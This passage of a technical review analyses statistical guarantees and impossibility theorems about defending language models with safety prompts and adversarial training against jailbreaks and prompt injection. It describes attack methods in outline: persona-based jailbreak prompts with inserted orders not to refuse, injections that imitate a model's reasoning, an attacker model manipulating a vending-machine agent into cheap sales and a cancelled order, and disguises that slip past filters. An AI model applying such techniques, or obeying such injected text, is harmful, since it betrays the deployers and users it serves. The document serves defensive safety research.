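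Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries, and note that real adversaries may adapt. An alternative is to search directly for rare failures by optimising the attack, but they point out that this can find failures too rare to matter in normal use, and can miss others if it searches in the wrong place. They also suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic and updating the forecast as queries come in. That would help detect a gradual shift in users' behaviour, but the forecast could not account for a new attacker until their queries began to arrive.

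## Statistical bounds for new requests and new attackers

After an automated search, a deployer wants to know whether the winning prompt will also hold for requests and attackers that the search didn't include. For new requests from the same source, statistics can give a usable answer even without a fresh test set. For new attackers, the best available inequality contains a term that testing with the old attacker cannot measure.

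### Charging a prompt for its improbability

The correction for K candidates gives each prompt an equal share of the permitted 5% error. These shares become too small to be useful when the proposer may write any text, because K is then enormous. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") divide the error unequally. Before the tests, the deployer fixes a prior, which assigns a probability P(h) to every possible prompt h, and prompt h receives a share of 0.05 × P(h). The probabilities sum to at most one, so the total chance of a false claim stays within 5% however many prompts the search considers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides the error among trained models in the same way, with larger shares for models that compress to fewer bits.

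A language model makes a natural prior for prompts, since it already assigns a probability to any text. The cost of a prompt is −ln P(h), measured in nats, and each additional nat makes the prompt about 2.7 times less probable. Setting the probability of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, equal to the prompt's share of the error gives the bound:

p_max = 1 − (0.05 × P(h))^(1/n) ≈ (cost of h + 3) / n.

This is the rule of three with the cost of the prompt added to the 3.

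Suppose the winning prompt has 30 tokens and each contributes 3 nats, for a total of 90. Suppose also that the prompt shows no failures in 2,000 tests that the search also used. The approximation gives a bound of 93/2,000, or 4.65%, and the exact formula gives 4.5%. If the deployer had fixed the prompt before the tests, the bound would have been 0.15%. Searching and testing on the same attacks therefore makes the bound about 30 times looser.

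The bound is higher for prompts that are longer or less probable under the prior. If the prior treats all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary as equally likely, 30 tokens contribute 311 nats and the bound rises to 14.5%. Three hundred tokens of ordinary English at 3 nats each would contribute 900 nats, for a bound of 36%. A better proof could not remove the dependence on length altogether. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed before a prompt's performance carries over to new ones, and both bounds grow in proportion to the prompt's length, apart from smaller terms.

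The calculation assumes that the tests do not depend on the prompt, and an attacker who tailors each attack to the current prompt seems to violate this. The deployer can address this by treating the harmful requests as the random sample. A request counts as a failure if the attacker, starting from scratch on a fixed budget, breaks it with the prompt in place. The calculation then gives an upper bound on the share of requests from the same source that this attacker would break. For the bound to hold, the attacker must not use anything learned from one request to attack another, and the deployer must attack all 2,000 requests again once the prompt is final.

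### How tight these bounds are in practice

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on image classification. The classifier, CLIP, compares an image with a short text prompt for each class and picks the best match. A greedy search built the prompts one token at a time, choosing whichever of 49,408 tokens gave the fewest errors on the training images. The language model LLaMA-7B supplied the prior. The table gives error rates and bounds for the larger of two CLIP models. The ImageNet prompts were handwritten, and the others came from the search.

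| Dataset | Training error | Test error | Bound, all tokens equally likely | Bound, language-model prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome | 7.0% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These bounds are unusually tight for deep learning, where many bounds on the error rate exceed 100%. Akinwande and colleagues also found that when they assigned some training labels at random, accuracy fell on both the training and test images. The search evidently could not find prompts that memorised the random labels. This helps explain why people can often tune a prompt on its own test set without overfitting much.

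On CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds the true error by 3.5 percentage points. Although small for an image classifier, that gap is large for a deployer who wants a failure rate below 1%. The gap grows quickly when data are scarce. With 20 training images per class, the bound was 63.4% and the test error was 13.8%.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to tighten the bound for small datasets by giving the prior some context. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech, with 150 to 300 labelled comments. Before computing a prompt's probability, they gave the language model a sentence announcing a prompt for classifying hate speech. An automatic search that minimised the bound itself then selected "Is this hate speech?", which had a negative log-probability of only 17.4 nats. The bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, compared with a test error of 11.2%. Without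 context in the prior, the search selected a different question, and the bound was 88.2%.

Searching only for accuracy produced a much longer prompt that listed protected characteristics and asked about intent. It had the lowest training error in the comparison (8.7%), but its test error was 14.1% and its error bound was 163%. This looks like overfitting, though the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlapped. Madras and colleagues concede that even their best bound is too loose to be useful on its own.

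The same technique should work for safety prompts. If a sentence of context lowered the complexity term in the example from 90 nats to 40, the bound would fall from 4.5% to 2.1%. The deployer has to choose that sentence without looking at the tests, or by using data that is not used to calculate the bound.

The bounds also depend on what the model has already been trained on. Akinwande and colleagues note that their bounds may fail if CLIP saw the training images before anyone began writing prompts. Similarly, a developer may have already trained a model to refuse the requests in a public benchmark such as AdvBench. Those requests would then be unusually easy for the model to refuse, and a test with no failures would be weak evidence about how it handles other requests of the same kind.

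### Using fresh queries instead

Holding back some tests usually gives a better bound than using them all in the search and adding a penalty, measured in nats, for that search. If the deployer in the example searches on 1,000 of the 2,000 attacks and then runs the frozen prompt on the other 1,000 without a failure, the bound is 0.3% instead of 4.5%. PAC-Bayes is mainly useful when fresh requests are hard to obtain, or for assessing a published prompt whose creators used all their data in the search.

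*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the hold-out approach. It starts with a list of candidate prompts and a set of queries drawn independently from the same source as those the model will face. For each candidate, it computes an upper bound on a chosen measure of risk. It returns every candidate whose bound is below a limit α, with a stated confidence that every returned prompt's true risk is within the limit. The deployer can then pick the most helpful of them.

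The measure of risk can be something other than an average. In a chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful replies broke this limit on held-out queries, but the most helpful prompt that the method accepted met it. The limit still allows up to 7.5% of replies to have any level of toxicity, so a deployer worried about jailbreaks would want something stricter. With a list of 20 prompts, the penalty for choosing among them is only ln 20, or 3 nats, per prompt. If one of them showed no failures in 3,500 tests, its failure rate would be below about 0.17%, provided the deployer had written the list before drawing the queries.

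### Bounding every possible response

Each test so far has used one response per attack, but the model might respond differently next time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes this source of uncertainty by bounding the probability that a given input produces a failure. It then samples inputs to make a claim about a whole distribution.

For each input, BEAVER explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A deterministic judge checks each finished response. The total probability of the failing responses is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding the unexplored probability gives an upper bound. In a toy example, a user asks for a command to list files, and the model fails if its command would delete files or change permissions. After eight computations by the model, BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total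 probability of 58% and one failure with a probability of 9%. The other 33% is unexplored, so the failure probability lies between 9% and 42%. These bounds are certain, given the judge's verdicts, and they tighten as the exploration continues.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 inputs per task and five open-weight models. They call an input risky if its failure probability is above 10%. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 54 inputs as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. The published 95% interval of 13.8% to 22.8% is for the share of the input distribution that BEAVER would certify as risky. Because undecided inputs count as not risky, only the lower end of the interval is a valid bound on the true share of risky inputs.

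A deployer defending a safety prompt needs the opposite calculation, which counts undecided inputs as risky. By that count, 158 of the 300 inputs are risky, so the true share could be as high as 58%. The same results also bound the average failure probability. BEAVER's upper bounds averaged 31.6% over the 300 inputs. Adding 7 points for sampling error puts the ASR per attempt over the whole distribution below 39%, at 95% confidence.

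What these figures mean depends on what the distribution contains. Each input combines a base request with a hostile system prompt built from known jailbreak material. A persona presents the request as legitimate, for instance by telling the model it is helping to restore corrupted records. After each sentence of the persona, a generator may insert one-line instructions, such as an order not to refuse, each with a 5% chance.

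| Task | Base requests | Personas | Extra instructions | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 50 | 1 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Insecure code | 32 | 9 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Toxic text | 50 | 10 | 20 | 5,000 |

The certificates therefore extend from 300 inputs to several thousand others made of the same parts. Strictly, they do not cover any base request beyond the 50 used, although Wadhwa and colleagues drew the toxicity requests at random from a set of 1,196. The distributions contain no optimised strings, long conversations or attacks that adapt to the model. "Adversarial" here means that the text is hostile, so the results should not be taken as guarantees against actual attackers.

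BEAVER also has practical limits. It needs the model's token probabilities and covers sampling only at the default temperature of 1. The experiments capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens because the number of branches grows with length, but harmful instructions usually run much longer. Wadhwa and colleagues also put the attacks in the system prompt, because they were studying models that anyone can download. A deployer could instead put a safety prompt there and move the attacks to the user's message. Testing a frozen prompt this way would be feasible, at about two minutes per input.

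### The theorem about unknown attackers

All these bounds hold for a stated source of attacks. RPO's theorem, the last of its theoretical results, goes further and offers a guarantee against an attacker that the search never met. Zhou and colleagues consider an old attacker, against which RPO optimised its suffix on n requests, and a new one. Let q be the probability that the new attacker is stronger than the old one on a random request. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

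reduction in the new attacker's ASR ≥ reduction in the old attacker's ASR on the n requests − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + n × q.

The last term has the wrong sign, because a stronger new attacker raises q and therefore raises the guaranteed reduction. With RPO's 25 training requests and q = 50%, the term adds 1,250 percentage points to a quantity that cannot exceed 100. Zhou and colleagues contradict the term in their own commentary, where they warn that RPO may become less effective when q is high.

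For a new attacker, Zhou and colleagues define the reduction in ASR as the new attacker's ASR *without* the suffix minus the *old* attacker's ASR with it. Suppose the suffix cuts the old attacker's ASR from 50% to 10% and the new attacker's from 90% to 80%. The new attacker's ASR actually falls by 10 points, but this formula gives 90 − 10 = 80. The definition doesn't measure how the new attacker does against the suffix, which a deployer needs to know.

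The proof contains two further mistakes. First, an intermediate step counts the requests on which the new attacker is stronger but omits those on which it is weaker. If the new attacker never succeeded, the reduction would be 0 − 10 = −10 points by definition, but under the proposition it would be at least the old attacker's 40. Second, the appendix sets the expected value of a single yes-or-no indicator to n × q instead of q. Correcting this would shrink the last term but not change its sign.

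The square-root term has a separate problem because its inequality assumes a suffix that does not depend on the sampled requests, but RPO chose its suffix to do well on those same 25. PAC-Bayes can account for the reuse by adding a penalty for the choice of suffix. For twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the penalty is 207 nats if all tokens are equally likely, and the sampling error becomes √((207 + 3)/50), or 205 percentage points. A useful bound from reused requests would require far more of them. RPO's experimental results do not rely on the theorem, so these errors do not affect them.

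### A version that holds

A correct inequality is easy to derive. Freeze the prompt and sort requests by which attackers break them with that prompt in place. The new attacker breaks some requests that the old one also breaks, and some that only the new one breaks. The requests that both break cannot outnumber all those that the old attacker breaks. Therefore

ASR of new attacker ≤ ASR of old attacker + u,

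where u is the share of requests on which only the new attacker succeeds. Both rates count requests, with each attacker free to design attacks against the frozen prompt.

The deployer can estimate the old attacker's ASR from n fresh requests. With 95% confidence, the inequality becomes

ASR of new attacker ≤ observed ASR of old attacker + √(ln 20/(2n)) + u.

With 25 fresh requests, the square-root term is 0.245, so sampling error alone adds about 24 percentage points to the bound. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 600 requests. If the old attacker breaks none of the 25, the exact formula for that case gives a bound of 11.3%, which is tighter but still large.

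Testing more requests shrinks the sampling error but does not change u, which cannot be determined from the old attacker's results. One possible new attacker succeeds only on requests that the old attacker already breaks, so u is zero. Another breaks every request, so u is 100% minus the old attacker's ASR. The old attacker's transcripts are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only those transcripts must give the same estimate for both. Even if the old attacker has failed on every one of 2,000 requests, u can be anything from zero to 100%. A PAC-Bayes bound does not help, because its prior covers the prompts that the proposer might write, not the attackers that might appear.

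Searching can even increase u. Suppose the old and new attackers break the same half of all requests before the search, so that u is zero. The search then stops the old attacker completely without affecting the new one. The old attacker's ASR, which the deployer measures, falls from 50% to zero, but u, which the deployer doesn't measure, rises from zero to 50%, so their sum stays the same.

RPO's results for GPT-4 on HarmBench suggest that something like this happens in practice. The new attacker's ASR minus the old one's is a lower bound on u. Take GCG as the old attacker and the unseen TAP as the new one. Without the suffix, the share of requests that only TAP broke was at least 15.3% (37.6% minus 22.3%). With the suffix, it was at least 26.8% (35.8% minus 9.0%). (GCG's strings came from an open model, so this was a weak version of GCG.)

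*TextReg* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary prompt optimisation, called "prompt distributional overfitting". An optimised prompt can keep performing well on held-out examples from the original source but get worse on related tasks. Such prompts are often longer and have accumulated narrow instructions for particular examples. Held-out requests from the old source would not expose this problem, so a deployer has to test with different attacks too.

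### What held-out attack families can say

A deployer can measure u for new attackers by keeping some attack families out of the search, freezing the prompt, and running the old and held-out attackers on the same fresh requests. If the deployer records which requests each attacker broke, u can be counted directly. Published results usually give only totals, which are consistent with a wide range of values for u. On Vicuna with RPO's suffix, AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, broke 59.5% of HarmBench requests, while PAIR broke 32.5%. The share that AutoDAN broke and PAIR didn't is therefore between 27.0% and 59.5%.

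The inequality shows what a deployer must assume about attackers that nobody has run yet. Once an attacker has run, its ASR can be measured directly. The usual assumption is that future families resemble the held-out ones. More precisely, if k held-out families and one future family were all random draws from the same pool, the future family would have at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of achieving a higher ASR than every held-out family.

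Against Vicuna with RPO's suffix, the four unseen attacks succeeded on 59.5% (AutoDAN), 37.2% (TAP), 17.7% (PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques) and 13.0% (Few-Shot) of HarmBench requests. If these were random draws from a pool of attack families, a fifth draw would have at most a 20% chance of exceeding the highest rate, 59.5%. It would take 19 held-out families to lower the chance of the next one exceeding the highest observed rate to 5%. Even if none of four held-out families succeeded on any request, up to 53% of the families in the pool could still succeed on some, at 95% confidence.

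The assumption of random draws is also hard to defend. Zhou and colleagues chose the six text attacks with the highest average success rates on HarmBench. That is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it does not produce a random sample. TAP is also so closely related to PAIR that it hardly counts as a separate family. Researchers publish new attacks because those attacks succeed where earlier ones fail, so the next family is likely to be stronger against current defences than one drawn at random from the existing families.

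Another option is to reweight the old results. Zollo and colleagues had toxicity scores for 40,000 ordinary chatbot queries but none for 38,961 hostile queries that people had written to provoke harmful output. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, used it to estimate how much more common each ordinary query would be in the hostile set, and resampled the scored data accordingly. The unadjusted data gave an upper bound on median toxicity of 0.00078, which failed because the true value was 0.00083. The adjusted bound of 0.0154 was valid but about 19 times the true value.

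This method needs a sample of the new attacker's inputs, though not the model's responses to them. It also assumes that the old data contain some inputs like the new ones, so it can't help with an attack technique that the old attacker never used. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are unlikely to have samples from a truly adversarial distribution in advance, because an attack they could easily anticipate would not be very adversarial.

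Held-out families are more reliable for showing that a prompt is weak. If one breaks 40% of fresh requests, that shows at least one attacker outside the search can do so, without any assumption about random draws. A deployer who can hold out only a few families should choose those that differ most from the ones in the search, since they are most likely to expose a large u.

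## Can a prompt be safe against every possible input?

Tests with known attackers can't measure how many more requests a new attacker would break, so some researchers have tried to reason about all inputs at once, and they have reached opposite conclusions. One group uses game theory to argue that if an attacker and a defender train against each other until neither can improve, no input will defeat the defender. Another group argues that as long as a model keeps any harmful tendency, some input will trigger it. Both arguments are largely valid, but they rest on different assumptions about what the defended model can do.

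### Why an equilibrium would be safe

Self-RedTeam is a training method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) justifies it with a theorem about a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker sends an input y, the defender responds, and a judge model gives the defender a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe response earns −1 and a safe one earns at least 0. A bare refusal earns 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

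At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Let V be the defender's average reward at the equilibrium.

1. The defender could switch to refusing every input, which would earn 0. Switching can't help at an equilibrium, so V ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending the same input y every time. That can't help either, so the defender's average reward on y is at least V.

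The defender's average reward is therefore at least 0 on every input y, including inputs nobody has ever sent. This is a universal claim in which S contains every string the attacker could choose. Liu and colleagues describe the end point of their training as a fully secure model, but accept that training may not reach it.

### The bound is an average over responses

Most models sample their responses, and the theorem limits only the average reward on each input. Suppose the attacker at equilibrium always sends a request that the defender should refuse, so that V = 0. On some other input, the defender gives a safe and helpful answer half the time (+1) and a harmful one half the time (−1). The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that input, and the equilibrium holds even though half of those responses are harmful. If safe responses could never earn more than 0, an average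 of 0 would require every response to be safe. So the helpfulness bonus, which discourages the defender from refusing everything, also weakens the guarantee.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every input, including those the attacker never sends. Such a defender never gives a response that scores below a refusal, so every response it might give scores at least 0.

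The proof is correct, but it assumes that the defender responds optimally to every input, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. Such a defender is safe whatever the attacker does. The defender trains only on the inputs it receives, and there is little reason to expect it to respond optimally to all the others.

### Do the premises hold in training?

Step 2 of the proof requires an attacker who can send any string. Self-RedTeam's attacker instead rewrites requests from a fixed dataset, and it earns an extra reward if the rewrite is still harmful or harmless, as the original was. It sends only one message, so the game doesn't cover multi-turn conversations. An attacker trained this way is unlikely ever to try a string that looks like nonsense.

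In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge. Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard as its judge, and in one test by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard missed every harmful response when harmless text surrounded the harmful part. A defender could therefore reach an equilibrium in the game WildGuard scores and still give harmful help surrounded by harmless text.

The reward in training also differs from the one in the theorem. The defender gains or loses an amount a depending on whether its response is harmless, and an amount b depending on whether it refuses when it should. If the judge mistakes a disguised harmful request for a harmless one, a refusal gets a reward of a − b and a harmful answer gets b − a. When a = b, both rewards are zero, so a reward of zero no longer implies that the response was safe.

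Step 1 requires a defender that can refuse everything. Training can bring a model much closer to this. In one version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 0.9% of disguised harmful requests, but it answered only 45.2% of harmless requests written to look suspicious.

Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium. One exists if both players have finitely many options and may randomise, but training can also cycle, as players of rock-paper-scissors do if each keeps switching to whatever beats the other's last move. Wen and colleagues concede that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they alternate between training the attacker and the defender instead. They then tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 harmful requests. The results gradually stabilised, which they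 interpret as reaching an equilibrium, but this would also happen if the attacker had merely stopped finding new kinds of attack.

### Being close to an equilibrium

A practical version of the theorem has to allow for some error. At an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Refusing everything would earn 0, so V ≥ −ε. Sending y every time can lower the defender's reward by at most ε, so the reward on y is at least V − ε. For every input y, then,

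average reward on y ≥ −2ε.

If safe responses score 0 and harmful ones score −1, the probability of a harmful response is at most 2ε on any input, or 2% when ε = 0.01. An attacker who found an input at this limit and sent it 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

Measuring ε is difficult. The deployer can estimate V by sampling the attacker's inputs and averaging the scores. But calculating how much the attacker could gain by switching requires finding the input on which the defender does worst. That means computing the same maximum over all attacks that a prompt search replaces with the strongest attack it finds.

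Suppose all of the current attacker's inputs fail and earn the defender 0, but a string that nobody has tried works half the time. The attacker could gain 0.5 by switching to that string, so ε is at least 0.5, even though every test so far suggests that it is zero. A search for better attacks can only put a lower bound on ε, so it can't prove that ε is small. A deployer who knew how much the attacker could gain would already know how the defender does on its worst input, and would not need the theorem.

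### What self-play has achieved

These theorems don't certify any trained model, but self-play may still be a good way to train one. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests disguised with known jailbreak tactics. The attack success rate was 67.5% before further training, 35.2% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 14.4% after self-play. Some of this gain came from refusing more, since the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. It answered 98.4% of them before further training, 95.2% after training on the fixed set, and 83.2% after self-play.

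The same researchers also tried attacks spread over three turns, with ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests. Self-play reduced the share of requests broken from 76% to 42% on Llama, but only from 88% to 80% on Qwen2.5-7B. The theorem doesn't cover these conversations because the attacker in the game sends only one message. The 14.4% is more relevant to the theorem because it comes from single messages. Liu and colleagues turned off random sampling in their safety tests, so each success was an input to which the model's default response was harmful. Unless the judge was badly wrong, training ended far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

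MAGIC trains the attacker and defender as separate models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of one benchmark's adversarial requests from 36.5% to 2.3%. Wen and colleagues also tested the defender against attack methods that weren't used in training. GCG succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on more than half (54.7%).

The *DARWIN* attacker, which beat the released MAGIC and LSA defenders, draws on 200 strategies and adds another layer of disguise when an attempt fails. It can send up to 60 queries per harmful request.

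| Released defender | Share of requests broken | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 12.5 |
| LSA | 92% | 20.6 |

These figures count a request as broken if any query works, so they are naturally higher than a single-attempt rate such as the 2.3%. The attacker also stored what had worked on earlier requests. But repetition can't explain much of the result for the smallest MAGIC model, which was broken after fewer than three queries on average. MAGIC's training had stabilized only against its own attacker.

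OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the largest published effort. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied collection of defending models, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to sell expensive items for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

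OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is an average failure rate against one attacker, which had finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. At an equilibrium, the attacker could not find a more successful strategy, but OpenAI reports no test in which GPT-Red was retrained against the finished model.

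Other attacks succeed more often. GPT-Red's precursors discovered a type of injection that imitates the model's own reasoning and worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says this type works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give an exact figure. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 1% chance of at least one success at the 0.05% rate, and a 54% chance at 3.8%.

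### Why some input might always work

The argument for the opposite conclusion treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text comes next. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved part with a small weight α and P₊ is a well-behaved part. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the attacker's prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋, each one makes P₋ more plausible as the source of the text. On average, each sentence adds at least β to the logarithm of the odds in favour of P₋.

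Suppose α is one in a billion, so the log-odds start at about −20.7, and each sentence adds 5. After five sentences the log-odds are about 4.3, and the model behaves like P₋ with a probability of almost 99%. In general, a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4) / β

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within η of the ill-behaved part's level. Training that made P₋ a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences in this example.

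Wolf and colleagues prove a separate result for safety prompts. They assume that the safety prompt is itself text typical of P₊, so each of its sentences moves the odds back towards good behaviour, and the attacker has to write enough to undo this. For a safety prompt of L sentences, an attack of the following length suffices with probability 1 − δ:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4) / β + (β′/β)L + (σ/β)√(L/δ) + 1.

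Here β′ is an upper limit on the average shift per sentence, and σ measures how much the shift varies. On Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. With ln(1/α) = 30 and δ = 0.1, an attack of about 21 sentences can overcome a ten-sentence safety prompt. The attack length needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the safety prompt, so a longer prompt gives more protection but can't block every attack.

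An automatic search might find a prompt that shifts the odds far more than ordinary text does, and the formula above does not cover such prompts. But any fixed prompt shifts the odds by a finite amount, so a long enough attack will still reverse the shift if P₋ keeps some weight and remains distinguishable from P₊ after the prompt.

In their experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to express disagreeable attitudes and used its sentences to attack the ordinary chat model. About three sentences were enough to change the chat model's behaviour, and adding a safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The fine-tuned copy stood in for P₋, the ill-behaved part of a model, which nobody knows how to extract. The behaviour they tested was also much milder than, for example, giving instructions for a weapon.

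### The assumption of a persistent harmful part

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing, but the theorem also requires P₋ to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt.

A model could produce a harmful sentence 1% of the time regardless of what came before, in which case no prompt could raise that probability. Such a model has no persistent harmful part. That part would have to produce harmful sentences more than half the time, so it would write ten in a row at least once in 1,024 tries. The whole model does so only once in 10^20 tries, so the part's weight in the model, α, can be at most about 10^−17. Longer runs lower this limit toward zero, so α cannot be positive.

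The disagreement is therefore about whether harmful text in the input makes further harmful text more likely. It evidently does for many models, and the Few-Shot attack relies on this by filling the input with examples of a model complying. Training might weaken the link, but Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times higher for Llama 2 after safety training than before it. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

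### Many harmful answers and few safe ones

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. Each concept has a set of possible responses, some harmful and some safe, and the model assigns each response a probability. An attack succeeds if it raises the total probability of the harmful responses above a threshold.

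Su and colleagues picture all the ways of assigning these probabilities as points in a space. Some points are so safe that the attacker, who can move the model only a limited distance, can't get from there to the harmful zone. If F is the fraction of the space that these points occupy, the theorem has the form

probability of a successful attack ≥ 1 − D × F,

where D is the highest density of trained models in the safe region, relative to an even spread over the whole space. F is tiny when harmful responses greatly outnumber safe ones. Su and colleagues consider this realistic, because there are countless ways to word harmful instructions but people can write only so many safe replies.

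The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is stronger than this bound supports. The probability refers to the models that training might have produced, not to attempts against one model. D × F is at least the share of those models that lie in the safe region, so if training put 99% of them there, the guaranteed chance of a successful attack would be at most 1%. Safety training aims to put models in that region, and the theorem does not show that it must fail.

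Su and colleagues also assume that training leaves harmful responses possible, and that the model doesn't answer every request in the same way. The second assumption rules out a defender that always refuses. The first has some support from how training works. Developers usually maximise a reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

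earlier probability × exp(reward/λ).

This can make a harmful response extremely unlikely, but not impossible if it was possible before. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both use this kind of penalty, so even perfect training would not produce a defender that is certain to refuse.

### Three replies

Wolf and colleagues suggest that a cap on prompt length could protect a model in theory, since the better aligned the model is (the smaller α is), the longer the prompt needed to undo its alignment. But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and a shorter prompt may also work, especially if it is an optimised string that shifts the odds much faster than ordinary sentences. Capping each message doesn't solve the problem either, because Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of their result for conversations in which the attacker spreads the text over many turns. The attacker then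 has to write more in total, because the model's refusals counteract some of the attack. A cap is also impractical for an agent that has to read long documents.

An external filter can replace a harmful response with a refusal, which the model might not produce on its own. Wolf and colleagues consider a judge that picks the best of n responses, and find that it adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the attack, or 1.4 sentences when n = 1,000 and β = 5. But their judge has to choose one of the n responses, while a filter can reject them all.

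*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has a similar exception. It considers wrappers that rewrite inputs before the model sees them, leave safe inputs unchanged and rewrite similar inputs in similar ways. Any input on the border between safe and unsafe has safe inputs arbitrarily close to it. Since the wrapper leaves those unchanged, it must leave the border input unchanged too. So no such wrapper can make every output clearly safe. The theorem does not apply to systems that can reject inputs, or to a fixed safety prompt, which changes every input. The border may also fall between the texts people can type, in which case no real input lies on it.

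These theorems do not apply to filters, but attackers can still fool them. *DARWIN*'s attacker got disguised versions of over 99% of HarmBench requests past each of two leading filters, though the model behind the filter might still have refused some of them. *DARWIN* also trains its own filter against the attacker. On attack families excluded from that training, the share of attacks the filter let through fell from 54% early in training to 26% at the end. Those attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the filter would probably do better.

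**Training the model to refuse.** Neither impossibility result applies to a model with no harmful tendency left, and training can at least reduce that tendency. Su and colleagues change the penalty in training so that, for harmful requests, the model is compared with an earlier version that has seen the request with a safety prompt in front of it. This draws the new model towards the safer behaviour, which it keeps when the prompt is gone. Averaged over eleven types of attack, the success rate on HarmBench fell from 42.0% with standard training to 37.0%. The TAP attack still succeeded on 51% of requests, so the harmful tendency remained.

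### What a safety prompt can choose from

The theorems don't contradict each other, because no single model satisfies the assumptions of both sides.

| | Equilibrium theorem | Wolf and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can send | Any string | Text of any length | Any wording of a harmful request, with limited effect |
| What the model can do | Refuse every input | Part of it stays harmful after any prompt | Harmful responses stay possible, and answers vary |
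| Conclusion | No input has a negative average reward | Some input makes the model behave badly | An attack probably exists, unless training made most models extremely safe |

Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a model that always refuses, because such a model has no persistent harmful part. Su and colleagues exclude such models by assumption. If a model does have a persistent harmful part that no defence can remove, the defender in the equilibrium argument can't switch to refusing everything, so step 1 of the proof fails.

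A deployer who searches for a safety prompt is in a weaker position than a developer who trains the weights, because the model is fixed and a prompt can only select among behaviours it is already capable of. The deployer could write "refuse every request", but the model may not obey on every input. Even the most obedient configuration that McCauley and colleagues tested followed the higher-priority instruction in 97.8% of cases, on inputs that no attacker had optimised.

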